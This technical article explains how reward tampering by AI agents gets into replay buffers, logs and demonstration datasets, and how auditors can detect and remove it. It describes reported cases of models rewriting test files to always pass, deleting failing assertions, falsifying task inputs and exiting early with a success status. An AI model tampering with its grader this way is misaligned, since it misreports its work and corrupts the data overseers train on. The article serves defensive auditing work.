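# Auditing and purging reward tampering from replay buffers, logs and demonstration datasets

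## What is reward tampering, and how does it get into stored training data?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is called the reward. A program usually computes it, for instance by running a test suite on code the system wrote, but a second model or a person can also do the scoring. Reward tampering occurs when the system raises its score by changing how the score is produced, usually without completing the task. Developers store many scored attempts and train later models on them, so a model can learn from a false score even if it never tampered with anything itself. Cleaning the data means finding the attempts that involved tampering and correcting or removing them before later models are trained on them.

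A *trajectory* is the stored record of one attempt, including its observations, actions, tool calls and rewards. The *original grader* is the program, model or person that scored the attempt at the time. The *recorded reward* is the stored score, and the *true reward* is the score the attempt would have received under the intended task.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment small enough to show every step from one edited file to a training set. The model must write an arithmetic expression that uses each of a few given numbers exactly once and equals a target. The Python file solution.py contains the problem and a blank for the expression, test.py contains the check, and the model can edit both. If the model finds no valid expression, it can rewrite test.py to always return True. The grader then runs test.py and records a reward of 1, the same as for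 a correct solution.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept every attempt that passed the tests, which left 15,599. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, had not solved the original problem. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find a solution, and those attempts went into the dataset as successes.

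### Tampering and gaming

*Reward hacking* means getting reward without doing the intended task, and tampering is one way to do it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function that mistakenly gives a high score to behaviour nobody wanted. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. A coding agent that hard-codes the expected answers to the tests it can see is gaming the reward, because the tests ran as written but were too weak. An agent that deletes the failing assertion is tampering, because it has changed the test used to compute its reward.

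Leike and colleagues point out that gaming and tampering may need different remedies. A more accurate reward function helps against gaming, while tampering calls for protecting the software, hardware and feedback behind the reward. Similarly, a single check may not find both in stored data. Running the original tests on the submitted code can expose a deleted assertion, but it can't detect hard-coded answers, because those answers pass the original tests.

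Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, also exclude gaming from their definition. They say a designer relies on certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the reward function's source code alone, and the agent tampers with the reward function when it makes one of those conditions fail. They accept that, under this definition, one cannot tell from states, actions and rewards alone whether tampering took place. One also has to know which part of the environment counted as the reward function and what the agent was allowed to change. For example, editing a test file is not tampering if the task was to update outdated tests. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, concede that tampering is tricky to define precisely, even when individual cases look clear.

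### What the agent interferes with

Leike and colleagues list four parts of the reward process that an agent might attack: the code, the observations it reads, the feedback that trains a learned reward function, and the memory location that holds the result. An attack on each part leaves a different trace in storage.

Rewriting test.py, deleting tests, and making the program exit early with a success status are all attacks on the *reward code*. The recorded reward is then the output of a corrupted program, but an uncorrupted copy of the program often still exists somewhere.

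When an agent tampers with the *reward inputs*, the reward function runs as intended but on false information. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. In the environment of Khalifa and colleagues, the model can similarly change the target number in solution.py to match an expression it can manage, and the intact check then approves the falsified problem. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming, so tampering and gaming overlap more than their definitions suggest. An auditor who applies even a perfect reward function to a stored trajectory will get the false reward again if the trajectory contains the falsified input.

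*Feedback* tampering manipulates the people or models whose judgements train the reward function. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, because this makes the user's preferences easier to satisfy and raises the ratings. The stored ratings are genuine in that the user gave them.

Finally, an agent can tamper with the *stored value* itself. REALab, a simulation platform that Kumar and colleagues built, has no protected reward channel. It stores the current reward as the distance between two simulated physical blocks, which the agent can push. Moving one block falsifies a single reading, while moving the other shifts the reference point for every later reading. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which used the same platform, describes this second kind of corruption as lasting for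 all subsequent steps. In a stored trajectory with that kind of corruption, many steps with false rewards would contain nothing suspicious, because the tampering happened earlier.

### What the experiments count

Most recent experiments measure reward hacking, the broader class that includes reward tampering, and their definitions of it differ. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies under the heading of reward hacking, one of reward tampering and one of gaming in reasoning tasks, and concludes that they measure "related but distinct phenomena".

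Coding studies differ at least as much in what they count. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models twenty hard tasks from large open-source projects and counted attempts to retrieve the finished fix from the repository's history or the surrounding filesystem. This is reward hacking, but the agents could not tamper with anything because they could only read files. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file, even when the final answer was correct. *FrogNano* (2026) treats weakening a graded test as a sign of intent but marks it ineffective, because the grading software overwrites the file. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changing the tests and over-fitting to visible tests as separate hacking behaviours.

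The meaning of "hack" can change even within one paper. In the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, a hack requires editing a file, so their 1.2% figure also measures tampering. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, they count solutions that hard-code the visible test values, which is gaming. A detection rate from one setting is weak evidence about the other, so any figure needs a label stating what it counts.

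Whether an audit counts acts of tampering or their outcomes matters for training data. If an agent edits a test and also writes a correct fix, the recorded reward may well equal the true reward. An audit of scores would then miss the edit, but a model trained to copy the episode would still learn to edit tests.

### Three kinds of store

A *replay buffer* stores past experience that a reinforcement learner repeatedly samples as training data. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built for language models. Each entry holds a whole episode, its reward, the probabilities the model gave to its outputs at the time, and a priority that determines how often the learner samples the entry.

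Most language-model training doesn't use a replay buffer. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls current practice "overwhelmingly on-policy", meaning the trainer generates fresh attempts, uses them for a few updates and discards them. A false reward then contributes to only those updates. But agent episodes with many tool calls take a lot of compute to generate, so several groups now reuse them, usually replaying some more often than others. One priority rule that Ma and colleagues describe favors episodes with larger rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1, nearly all the replay goes to episodes that the grader accepted, including tampered ones.

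Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, rank attempts by the size of their advantage, which measures how far an attempt's reward lies from the average for the same prompt. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard problem and the only pass comes from tampering. Before any rescaling, that attempt's advantage is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. An honest pass on an easier problem, where six of eight attempts succeed, has an advantage of only 0.25, so the tampered attempt ranks above it. Limiting the influence of old entries gives some protection. Yoo and colleagues evict them, and Ma and colleagues let an entry's priority decay exponentially with the number of training steps since it was collected.

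A *log* is a record of what a system did, whether or not anyone planned to train on it. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, gathered 635,886 sessions of coding agents working in public GitHub repositories, including prompts, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and failed runs. Logs become training data through offline reinforcement learning, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define as learning from previously collected data without collecting more. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) does this with an archive of code submissions, taking rewards from the recorded execution outcomes. This is attractive largely because the programs don't have to be run again, but without rerunning them, nobody finds out whether a recorded outcome was false. A log may also have no rewards. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBrew*,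 train an agent on raw trajectories with no task verifier or quality filter, and use their method to assign credit to actions.

A *demonstration dataset* consists of trajectories for a model to imitate, often produced by another model and kept because they scored well. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes discarding failed trajectories and training on the rest as a standard method for training agents. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, describes running the model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks through three agent programs and keeping the 40,820 trajectories that passed every unit test.

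### How a false reward reaches a later model

The route depends on how the later model learns. A value-based learner estimates, for each state, how much reward will follow from it. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it computes the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V is the current estimate and γ a discount on future reward. It then moves V(s) a fraction of the way along δ.

In a short tampered episode, an agent starts in state A with a bug it cannot fix. It opens the test file, which puts it in state B, and then deletes the failing assertion. The episode ends and the grader records a reward of 1. In this example, all value estimates start at 0, γ is 1, and each update corrects half of the error. On the first replay, V(B) rises from 0 to 0.5, while V(A) stays at 0 because V(B) was still 0 when A was updated. On the second replay, the error at A is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so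 V(A) rises to 0.25. More replays push both values toward 1. With the true reward of 0, neither would have changed. The learner now assigns a higher value to having the test file open, and the false reward has also changed its estimate for state A, which many honest episodes pass through.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, raise or lower the probability of the actions in an episode according to its reward relative to a baseline, without needing a table of values. A false pass raises the probability of the whole sequence of actions, including the test edit.

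Imitation learning uses the recorded reward only to choose which trajectories to keep. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gives the usual training loss as the average of −log π(y | h), where h is everything the agent has seen so far, y is its response, and π(y | h) is the probability that the model in training gives to that response. The loss contains no reward, so every response in a kept trajectory is a target to copy. Relabelling, which keeps a trajectory and replaces its recorded reward, therefore helps a learner that uses rewards but has no effect on an imitator unless somebody applies the filter again and drops the episode.

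### Why keeping the successes concentrates tampering

Suppose that a model makes N attempts. A fraction p are honest successes, a fraction h are successful tampering, and the rest fail. A filter that keeps whatever the original grader accepted retains pN + hN trajectories, of which hN are tampered. The tampered share of the kept data is

h / (p + h)

With p at 60% and h at 1%, the share is 1/61, or about 1.6%. With p at 2% and the same h, it is 1/3, or about 33%. The share is higher in the second case because there are fewer honest successes, even though the model tampered equally often in both.

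The denominator p + h is the acceptance rate, which any developer who filters this way can measure. Filtering divides the raw tampering rate by this number. Khalifa and colleagues kept roughly 97% of their attempts, so filtering barely raised the share of tampered data. Acceptance rates are lower on software tasks. *Polar* (2026) reports 504 accepted trajectories from 1,638 attempts, or 30.8%, with more than 50% accepted in some repositories and less than 20% in others. It doesn't report a tampering rate, but if 1% of the attempts in every repository had been successful tampering, the accepted data would be 3.2% tampered overall, under 2% in the easiest repositories and over 5% in the hardest.

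Holding h fixed probably understates the tampering on hard tasks. Gui found that attempts to recover the answer were rare on easy problems and clustered on the hardest ones, and that o4-mini cheated when it was stuck. Gui studied a different kind of hacking, but the incentive is the same, and the results suggest that h tends to be high where p is low. An average then hides the problem. If half of all attempts go to easy tasks (p = 60%, h = 0.1%) and half to hard ones (p = 2%, h = 2%), only about 3.3% of the pooled dataset is tampered, but half of its demonstrations on hard tasks are fakes. When p is zero, every accepted trajectory is a hack. Khalifa and colleagues point to ImpossibleBench, a benchmark designed to work this way, on which frontier models reached cheating rates of 76%.

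Repeated sampling also makes tampering more likely to enter the dataset. According to *SWE-Trail* (2026), a common way to build these datasets is to sample several trajectories for each issue and keep those that pass the tests or satisfy a judge. If a model makes 16 independent attempts at a task it cannot solve, and each attempt has a 1% chance of successful tampering, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Out of 1,000 such tasks, about 150 would enter the dataset with only tampered trajectories.

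### Measuring a check

Every trajectory in a filtered dataset has already passed the original grader, so any further check should be judged by what it catches among these trajectories.

Two rates measure how well a check detects tampering. *Recall* is the share of accepted tampered trajectories that the check flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of honest trajectories that it wrongly flags. Recall counts only accepted trajectories because only those are in the dataset, and this restriction can change the result greatly. Suppose a model tampers 100 times, and 80 of the attempts fail because the grading software restores the original tests. The other 20 succeed and are accepted. A check that flags all 80 failures and 5 of the 20 successes has a recall of 85% over all attempts, but only 25% over the accepted ones.

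Computing recall also requires knowing which accepted trajectories are tampered, and experiments can be set up to provide this. Khalifa and colleagues can calculate the true reward exactly, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains models on the verdicts of a leaky evaluator while keeping a strict one only for auditing. An ordinary log or demonstration set includes neither the exact true reward nor verdicts from a separate strict evaluator.

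The two rates, together with the share of tampering at the start, determine what remains after cleaning. If c is the starting share, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then removing every flagged trajectory leaves a tampered share of

c(1 − R) / [c(1 − R) + (1 − c)(1 − F)]

If a check catches 80% of tampered examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, removing everything it flags would reduce the tampered share of the dataset that began at 1.6% to about 0.35%. The dataset that began 33% tampered would still be about 9.5% tampered, far above the roughly 1% that Khalifa and colleagues found could be enough to affect a model's later training.

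## What does recomputing rewards with a trusted function catch?

The most direct way to check a stored reward is to recompute it. An auditor scores the stored trajectory with a *trusted function*, a reward computation that the agent could not influence, and compares the result with the recorded reward. For coding data, the trusted function is often a set of held-out tests. Recomputation catches changes the agent made to the reward code or the stored reward, because neither affects the new score. It misses cases where the agent falsified the information that the trusted function reads, or exploited a loophole that the function shares with the original grader.

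### The procedure

Recomputation depends on what the developer stored. To re-score the answer to a maths problem, an auditor needs only the question, the answer and the reference solution. Software tasks require the repository as it stood before the agent began, the agent's changes, and the versions of the libraries it used. An auditor could re-score a written answer from an entry in Ma and colleagues' replay buffer, but would have to rebuild the agent's files before running tests on them.

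The auditor then runs the trusted function on a machine that the agent never had access to. Where possible, the function's inputs should also come from sources the agent could not edit. In the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, for example, the auditor should take the target number from the original problem set and not from solution.py, which the model could edit.

Next, the auditor compares the two scores. Pass/fail rewards should match exactly, while continuous rewards need a tolerance, since simulators and model-based graders rarely give the same number twice. A disagreement doesn't prove tampering, because a test may pass only some of the time or a library may have changed since the episode. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback mechanism needs, and even random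 exploration can corrupt a reward. Whether or not the agent tampered, the recorded reward is wrong for training.

For each disagreement, the auditor either relabels the trajectory with the recomputed reward or quarantines it, keeping it out of training until someone finds the cause. Quarantining every disagreement can exclude legitimate data. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested a similar rule in a small simulated world, discarding every step whose reward differed enough from a learned prediction. The agent didn't reach the best possible performance because the rule also discarded legitimate new information.

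Finally, the auditor has to recompute everything the training system derived from the old reward. These values are easy to overlook because they are often stored in separate fields or files.

### Advantages, targets and priorities

An attempt's advantage depends on the rewards of all the other attempts at the same prompt. *Learning to Adjudicate* (2026), a paper on judging the relevance of online shopping results, uses the common formula

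Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (std + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that a group of eight attempts contains one honest pass, one tampered pass and six failures. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so both passes have an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. After the auditor changes the tampered reward to 0, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to 0.33. The honest pass now has an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven attempts have −0.38. The false reward had distorted all eight advantages, so correcting only the tampered attempt would leave seven of them wrong.

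A false reward can also corrupt the stored value targets for earlier steps in the same episode. If each step's target is the sum of rewards from that step onward, one inflated reward at the end of a 20-step episode raises all 20 targets.

Some systems also use the old reward to decide what to store. *RLEP* (2025) keeps a pool of trajectories that reached a verified correct answer and adds some of them to each group of new attempts. *Learning to Adjudicate* stores a trajectory only if its final label was correct and its format was valid, and keeps at most eight per input. In such systems, an auditor who lowers a reward to 0 must also remove the trajectory from the pool of successes.

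Replay priorities can delay a correction. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) gives the standard priority as

p = |δ| + ε

where δ is the learner's prediction error on that step. The system updates the priority only when it replays the step. Suppose a learner has replayed a tampered step with a reward of 1 so often that it predicts 1 almost perfectly. The error is then close to 0, and so is the priority. If the auditor changes the reward to 0, the actual error jumps to about 1 in size, but the stored priority stays near 0. The learner will therefore rarely replay the step that would correct its prediction, unless the auditor refreshes the priority as well.

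Refreshing priorities should take little time. Ma and colleagues already update all of them once per training iteration to account for age, which takes 50–100 milliseconds for 100,000 entries and runs in the background. Running the trusted function would probably take up most of an audit's time.

A priority can even feed back into later rewards. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, computes a priority from a verifier's score and the reward for the answer:

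p = |S| + (1 − R)

where S is the verifier score and R the answer reward. On later attempts at the same prompt, it adds a bonus of 0.15 × min(p/2, 1) to the verifier reward. If a false verifier score of 1 replaced a true score of 0 on a correct answer, p would be 1 instead of 0, and later attempts would receive an extra 0.075. The buffer keeps the highest-priority entry for each prompt, so the inflated value could stay there for a long time. Correcting the original reward alone would not remove the bonus.

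### Why a value network stays contaminated

Relabelling does not change the weights of a value network that has already trained on false rewards. In the update rule from the previous section, relabelling corrects the reward r, but the network still estimates the value of the next state, V(s′), and earlier false rewards may have inflated that estimate.

In the earlier example of the deleted assertion, suppose many replays have pushed the values of state A (the start) and state B (the test file open) to 1 before the auditor corrects the reward to 0. On the first corrected replay, V(B) falls to 0.5, but V(A) stays at 1 because its target was V(B), which was still 1. V(A) falls to 0.75 on the second replay and 0.5 on the third. Undoing the damage takes several replays even in this two-step episode, and the correction has to travel further back in longer ones. If the auditor deletes the episode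 instead, and no other episode visits B, nothing in the buffer will lower V(B).

Neural networks add a further complication because they use the same weights to estimate the values of similar states. A false reward for editing one test file can raise the estimated value of opening other test files, even in states that appear in no tampered episode. The policy may then have learned to seek out those states.

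A contaminated network is also unreliable for checking whether new data is safe. Opryshko and colleagues tried checking the agent's policy before and after each training update, using the agent's own current estimates, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changed only after the value network had begun to rate the new behaviour more highly, and by then the reward model also rated it highly.

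The safest repair is to go back to a checkpoint from before the first tampered episode and retrain on the corrected data. If no such checkpoint exists, the developer can reset the value network, along with any delayed copy that supplies its targets, and retrain it on the corrected buffer. The policy has to be dealt with separately, because resetting the value network doesn't remove the policy's learned behavior.

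### A precedent in robotics

Relabelling a whole buffer is established engineering practice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) trained simulated robots on rewards from a model that learned to predict which of two short clips a teacher would prefer. Each new round of comparisons changed the reward model and made the stored rewards outdated, so PEBBLE recomputed the reward of every step in the buffer after each update, about once every 20 episodes on the locomotion tasks.

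They tested how much this mattered on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding a period of unsupervised exploration before the task improved it further. The paper shows both results as learning curves and gives no single figure for the gain. During exploration, the buffer stored rewards for visiting unfamiliar states, which had nothing to do with walking. Relabelling replaced those rewards and made the steps useful for learning to walk, so experience can be worth keeping even when its recorded reward is entirely wrong for the task.

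Lee and colleagues were addressing outdated rewards, not tampering. In the benchmark experiments, a scripted teacher made its comparisons using the true task reward, and the robot could not interfere with the teacher. The ablation therefore shows that relabelling a whole buffer is practical and can help the learner, but it doesn't measure how much tampering the same procedure would catch. Relabelling also took little compute, because each reward came from a few small neural networks. Rerunning thousands of software projects would take far more. The published algorithm includes no step that resets the value network after relabelling, which may be acceptable when the reward model changes gradually but is riskier when some old rewards were badly wrong.

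### Re-scoring language-model trajectories

Research on replay for language models has focused more on a different kind of staleness, which arises when an older version of the model produced the data. *ExGRPO* (2025) criticises three earlier replay methods for omitting importance weighting, which corrects for this. Importance weighting adjusts how strongly an old trajectory affects the update, but it does not correct a false reward.

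*Learning to Adjudicate* comes closer to what an auditor needs. To reuse scarce successes, it scores fresh and replayed trajectories with the same reward pipeline, then computes advantages over the combined group. If the agent exploited that pipeline to get an undeserved reward, the replayed trajectory would probably get one again, so a developer who wanted to audit with this design would have to put a trusted function in the pipeline.

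Other systems can already write new scores into a replay buffer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model that can read images to score each of a robot's attempts three times from ten frames. It writes the relabelled steps to the buffer, and the value network trains on them. By default it re-scores only the successful attempts, because it aims to give the learner a more detailed reward. An auditor would also start with the successes, since those are the episodes the original grader accepted. But a verifier that sees only ten frames can miss what happened between them, and it would accept a falsified scene if the frames showed one.

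Relabelling rewards would have no effect on training that doesn't use them. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trains a model to imitate all the archived responses from an earlier training run, whether correct or incorrect. The paper also describes a form of replay that does use rewards, which relabelling the same archive would affect.

### Altered code and altered values

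Recomputation works best when the agent changed the reward code. If an agent rewrote test.py to always return True, the auditor runs the original test.py on the expression the agent submitted. The expression fails, the recomputed reward is 0, and the mismatch with the recorded reward exposes the false pass. The auditor doesn't need to know how the agent changed the code, but does need an unaltered copy that scores the expression correctly.

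Altered stored values are just as easy to catch. In Kumar and colleagues' REALab simulations, where the distance between two blocks stores the reward, an agent that pushes the reference block back by 5 units makes every later reward 5 too high. In one apple-collecting task, an ordinary reinforcement learner went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Recomputing the reward from the task itself would expose the error at every step, even long after the agent moved a block.

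Kumar and colleagues measure this kind of corruption by comparing the value the system wrote with the value it later read. A developer can do the same with a training log by having the grader send a second copy of each reward to storage the agent can't reach. Comparing the two copies would catch altered values without rerunning anything, but not false rewards that the grader itself computed.

### Altered inputs

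The apple task also shows where recomputation fails. Its reward is the change in the agent's score, and the score has its own register, which the agent can also move. Recomputing the reward from the score register would catch the tampering if the agent moved only the reward register, but would reproduce the false reward if the agent moved the score register. To catch both, the trusted function would have to read the score from the simulator's internal state.

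Opryshko and colleagues tested a method that screens each new step before it enters the buffer. The method first fits a reward model to data that contains no hacking. When a new step's reward differs from the model's prediction, the method trains one copy of the agent with the step and another without it. It then scores the behaviour of both copies with the reward model and the value network, and admits the step only if including it does not lower the score. In one task, the agent earns rewards for watering tomatoes, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. A good reward model was not enough to prevent hacking there because its inputs were false. The method prevented hacking only when it scored behaviour with a model of the world that tracked the true state of the tomatoes.

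Outside simulations, an auditor may have no internal state to read. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages an economy and influences how surveys are conducted, so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not. Recomputing the unemployment rate from the same survey answers would give the same false figure. The auditor would need a different source, such as payroll records that the system could not affect.

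Manipulated human feedback causes a similar failure. If an assistant has changed what its user wants, asking the user to rate the episode again will produce the same inflated rating, and a reward model trained on those ratings will reproduce it. A rater the assistant never influenced could give a different score, but may not know what the user originally wanted.

### Shared loopholes

A trusted function can also be wrong in the same way as the original grader. Suppose an agent writes a program that exits with a success status before any test has run. If the auditor runs the original tests in the same way on a clean machine, the program exits early again and the tests appear to pass. The agent never touched the clean machine, but the trusted function ran the agent's code and relied on its exit status. A function that runs submitted code is trustworthy only if that code cannot control the verdict.

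Recomputing rewards misses reward gaming for the same reason. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated robot trained on a standard benchmark reward learned to walk on one leg and still achieved the maximum score. Recomputing its rewards with a perfect copy of that reward function would give the maximum score again.

Opryshko and colleagues ran an ablation that closely resembles relabelling with a trusted function. They switched off the screening and trained agents on rewards from a frozen reward model fitted to hack-free data. In five of the seven tasks, this worked as well as training on the true reward. In the tasks where the frozen model contained errors, performance collapsed. In one of these tasks, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses reward for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. Agents trained on the frozen model hacked the reward in this task,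 and their true performance fell sharply. In one run of a simulated walking robot, the agent's predicted return climbed far above anything it could achieve.

The five successes are encouraging, but the tasks were small simulations with clean data for fitting the model. For the grid-based tasks, that data came from versions of the environment where hacking was impossible. In one of those tasks, the researchers also tried the full screening method without clean data, and it did no better than an unprotected learner. A developer who wants to fit a trusted function to old logs therefore needs to know already that some of those logs are clean.

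### An illustrative buffer

How much recomputing catches depends on the mix of tampering. Suppose a buffer of 10,000 episodes contains 100 in which tampering earned a false reward. In 60 of them the agent altered the reward code or the stored value, in 30 it altered the inputs, and in 10 it used a loophole that the trusted function shares. This split is illustrative, and a real buffer could look very different.

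| What the agent did | Episodes | Caught when the function reads the stored observations | Caught when the function reads protected inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered reward code or stored value | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Altered inputs | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Used a shared loophole | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 90 |

If the trusted function reads the observations stored with each episode, recall is 60%, and 40 false rewards remain in the relabelled buffer. Giving the function protected inputs raises recall to 90% without changing the reward calculation, but catching the last 10 false rewards would require a better function.

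The 40 tampered episodes that the function missed are 0.4% of all 10,000 episodes, but they can make up a larger share of a demonstration set. Suppose that the original grader accepted only 2,000 episodes, including all 100 tampered ones, and that a developer wants to use the accepted episodes as demonstrations. Tampered episodes make up 5% of that set before the audit. After the auditor removes the 60 that the function caught, the other 40 make up about 2.1% of the remaining 1,940.

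The trusted function can also flag honest episodes. If it gives a different reward from the original grader on 1% of the 9,900 honest episodes, it flags 99 of them along with the 60 tampered ones. About 62% of the flagged episodes are then honest, so an auditor who treated every mismatch as tampering would be wrong about most of them.

Recall measured on one buffer can also be badly wrong for the next, because the mix of tampering may change over time. If a developer protects the reward code and keeps training, any tampering that still succeeds has to come from altered inputs or shared loopholes. If the split between reward-code tampering, altered inputs and shared loopholes were 10/30/60 instead of 60/30/10, the same function reading the same stored observations would have a recall of 10% instead of 60%.

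### What an auditor can learn in principle

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when it is possible to learn the true reward from corrupted observations. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. They then add a corruption function C. If R(s) is the true reward in state s, the agent observes

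R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower state and leaves rewards unchanged in states without corruption. The model covers tampering, faulty sensors and badly specified rewards.

Their first result is a lower bound on regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy that knows the environment. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

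The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mirror environment has the true reward 1 − R(s) and a corruption function that first flips its input back: C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). Its observed reward is Cₛ(1 − (1 − R(s))) = Cₛ(R(s)), exactly as in the original. The agent sees the same rewards in both environments and so behaves identically, but its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so it can't do well in both. An auditor faces the same problem. Both environments would produce identical logs, so no analysis of the states, actions and recorded rewards could reveal which environment a log came from, and so whether its rewards are true. The auditor needs outside information or an assumption about the corruption.

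Everitt and colleagues next assume that the designers can guarantee that certain states are safe from corruption, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail under these assumptions. They construct environments in which even an agent that tries to maximise true reward has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so when it observes a high reward in a corrupt state, it has no other observation to check that reward against.

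*Decoupled feedback* removes this restriction. An agent in state s can now receive a report about the reward of a different state s′. If the agent can reach every state, Everitt and colleagues prove that it can learn the entire true reward function in finite expected time, provided that each state s′ meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state, or
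- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. At most q reports can be wrong, so the correct ones form a majority when there are more than 2q reports. Three reports are enough if one state may be corrupt, and five are enough if two may be.

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. In one of the paper's examples, there are two states, at most one of which is corrupt, and both report that the first state's reward is 0 and the second's is 1. The theorem requires three reports, but two are enough here because they agree and could both be wrong only if both states were corrupt. The agent can therefore conclude that the rewards are 0 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learner would receive only each state's report about itself, so it could not rule out that both rewards are 0 or that both are 1.

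An auditor who recomputes rewards on a clean machine is trying to create a safe state from which to observe the others. Where no single function is fully trustworthy, the majority condition suggests using several independent graders. But the theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent makes the observation, not on which state it observes. If ten graders read the same falsified file, all ten can be wrong. Outvoting them would take at least 11 more graders that didn't read that file, so adding independent sources of information is more useful than just adding graders.

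A developer can also build this separation into data collection. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* has the agent ask for feedback on a separately sampled action rather than the one it takes. An action that corrupts the feedback then no longer automatically receives the inflated approval. An auditor can't add this separation to an old log that contains feedback only on the actions taken.

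### Is any feedback outside the agent's influence?

The positive theorem is useful only if safe observations exist. Kumar and colleagues doubt that they will exist in many important applications, especially those that rely on human feedback. REALab includes a true reward that the agent cannot influence, but they use it only for evaluation and note that it may be efficiently computable only in a simulation.

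Kumar and colleagues also describe settings where feedback can be secure. A simulated environment can keep its reward channel separate from the simulated world, and a robotics laboratory can keep the robot physically away from the computers that calculate its reward. Learning from data collected in advance also removes most opportunities for tampering, because the agent does not act while it learns. But they expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which gives the agent new chances to interfere.

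Recomputing rewards after an episode has ended prevents the agent from altering the function or its output while the auditor runs it. It doesn't protect the function's inputs, because the system recorded them while the agent was still acting. If the next version of the agent can write to the storage that holds the logs or the trusted function, the function and its output are no longer protected either.

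Sometimes a trustworthy measurement exists but is impractical to make often. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an AI trading firm that inflates its reported profit by altering how it values assets that are hard to price. The firm could check the valuation by selling everything. If it received only $10 for assets it had valued at $1 million, the valuation was clearly corrupt. But selling everything regularly would be costly, so the firm might lose a great deal before it discovered the problem. A developer faces the same tradeoff when a trusted function is impractical to run on every stored episode, and may be able to recompute rewards for only a sample.

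## How well do held-out tests, clean re-runs and file checks work on coding data?

Coding trajectories are easier to audit than most because each episode ends with a program that an auditor can rerun. The auditor can run the final code against tests the agent never saw, rerun it in a fresh environment with the original grader, or compare the grader's files before and after the episode. Held-out tests mainly expose code that works only on the tests the agent could see, while clean re-runs and file comparisons mainly expose interference with the grader. None of these checks can detect a correct answer that the agent copied, and held-out tests also reject some honest work.

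### Setting up the checks

A developer can get *held-out tests* by setting aside some of the original tests before the episode or writing new ones afterwards. The auditor then flags any trajectory whose code passed the visible tests but fails a held-out one.

A *clean re-run* recomputes the reward with the original tests. The auditor starts from a fresh copy of the environment, restores the grader from a copy the agent could not reach, and transfers only the files the agent was supposed to submit. Copying the agent's whole working folder may also copy the tampering.

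A *file check* looks for changes to the grader files without running the code. Before the episode, the developer computes a hash of each grader file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A different hash after the episode means that something edited or deleted the file. But an agent that edits a test, runs it and then restores the original text will leave the same hash, so the auditor should also search the log for writes to those files.

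### EvilGenie

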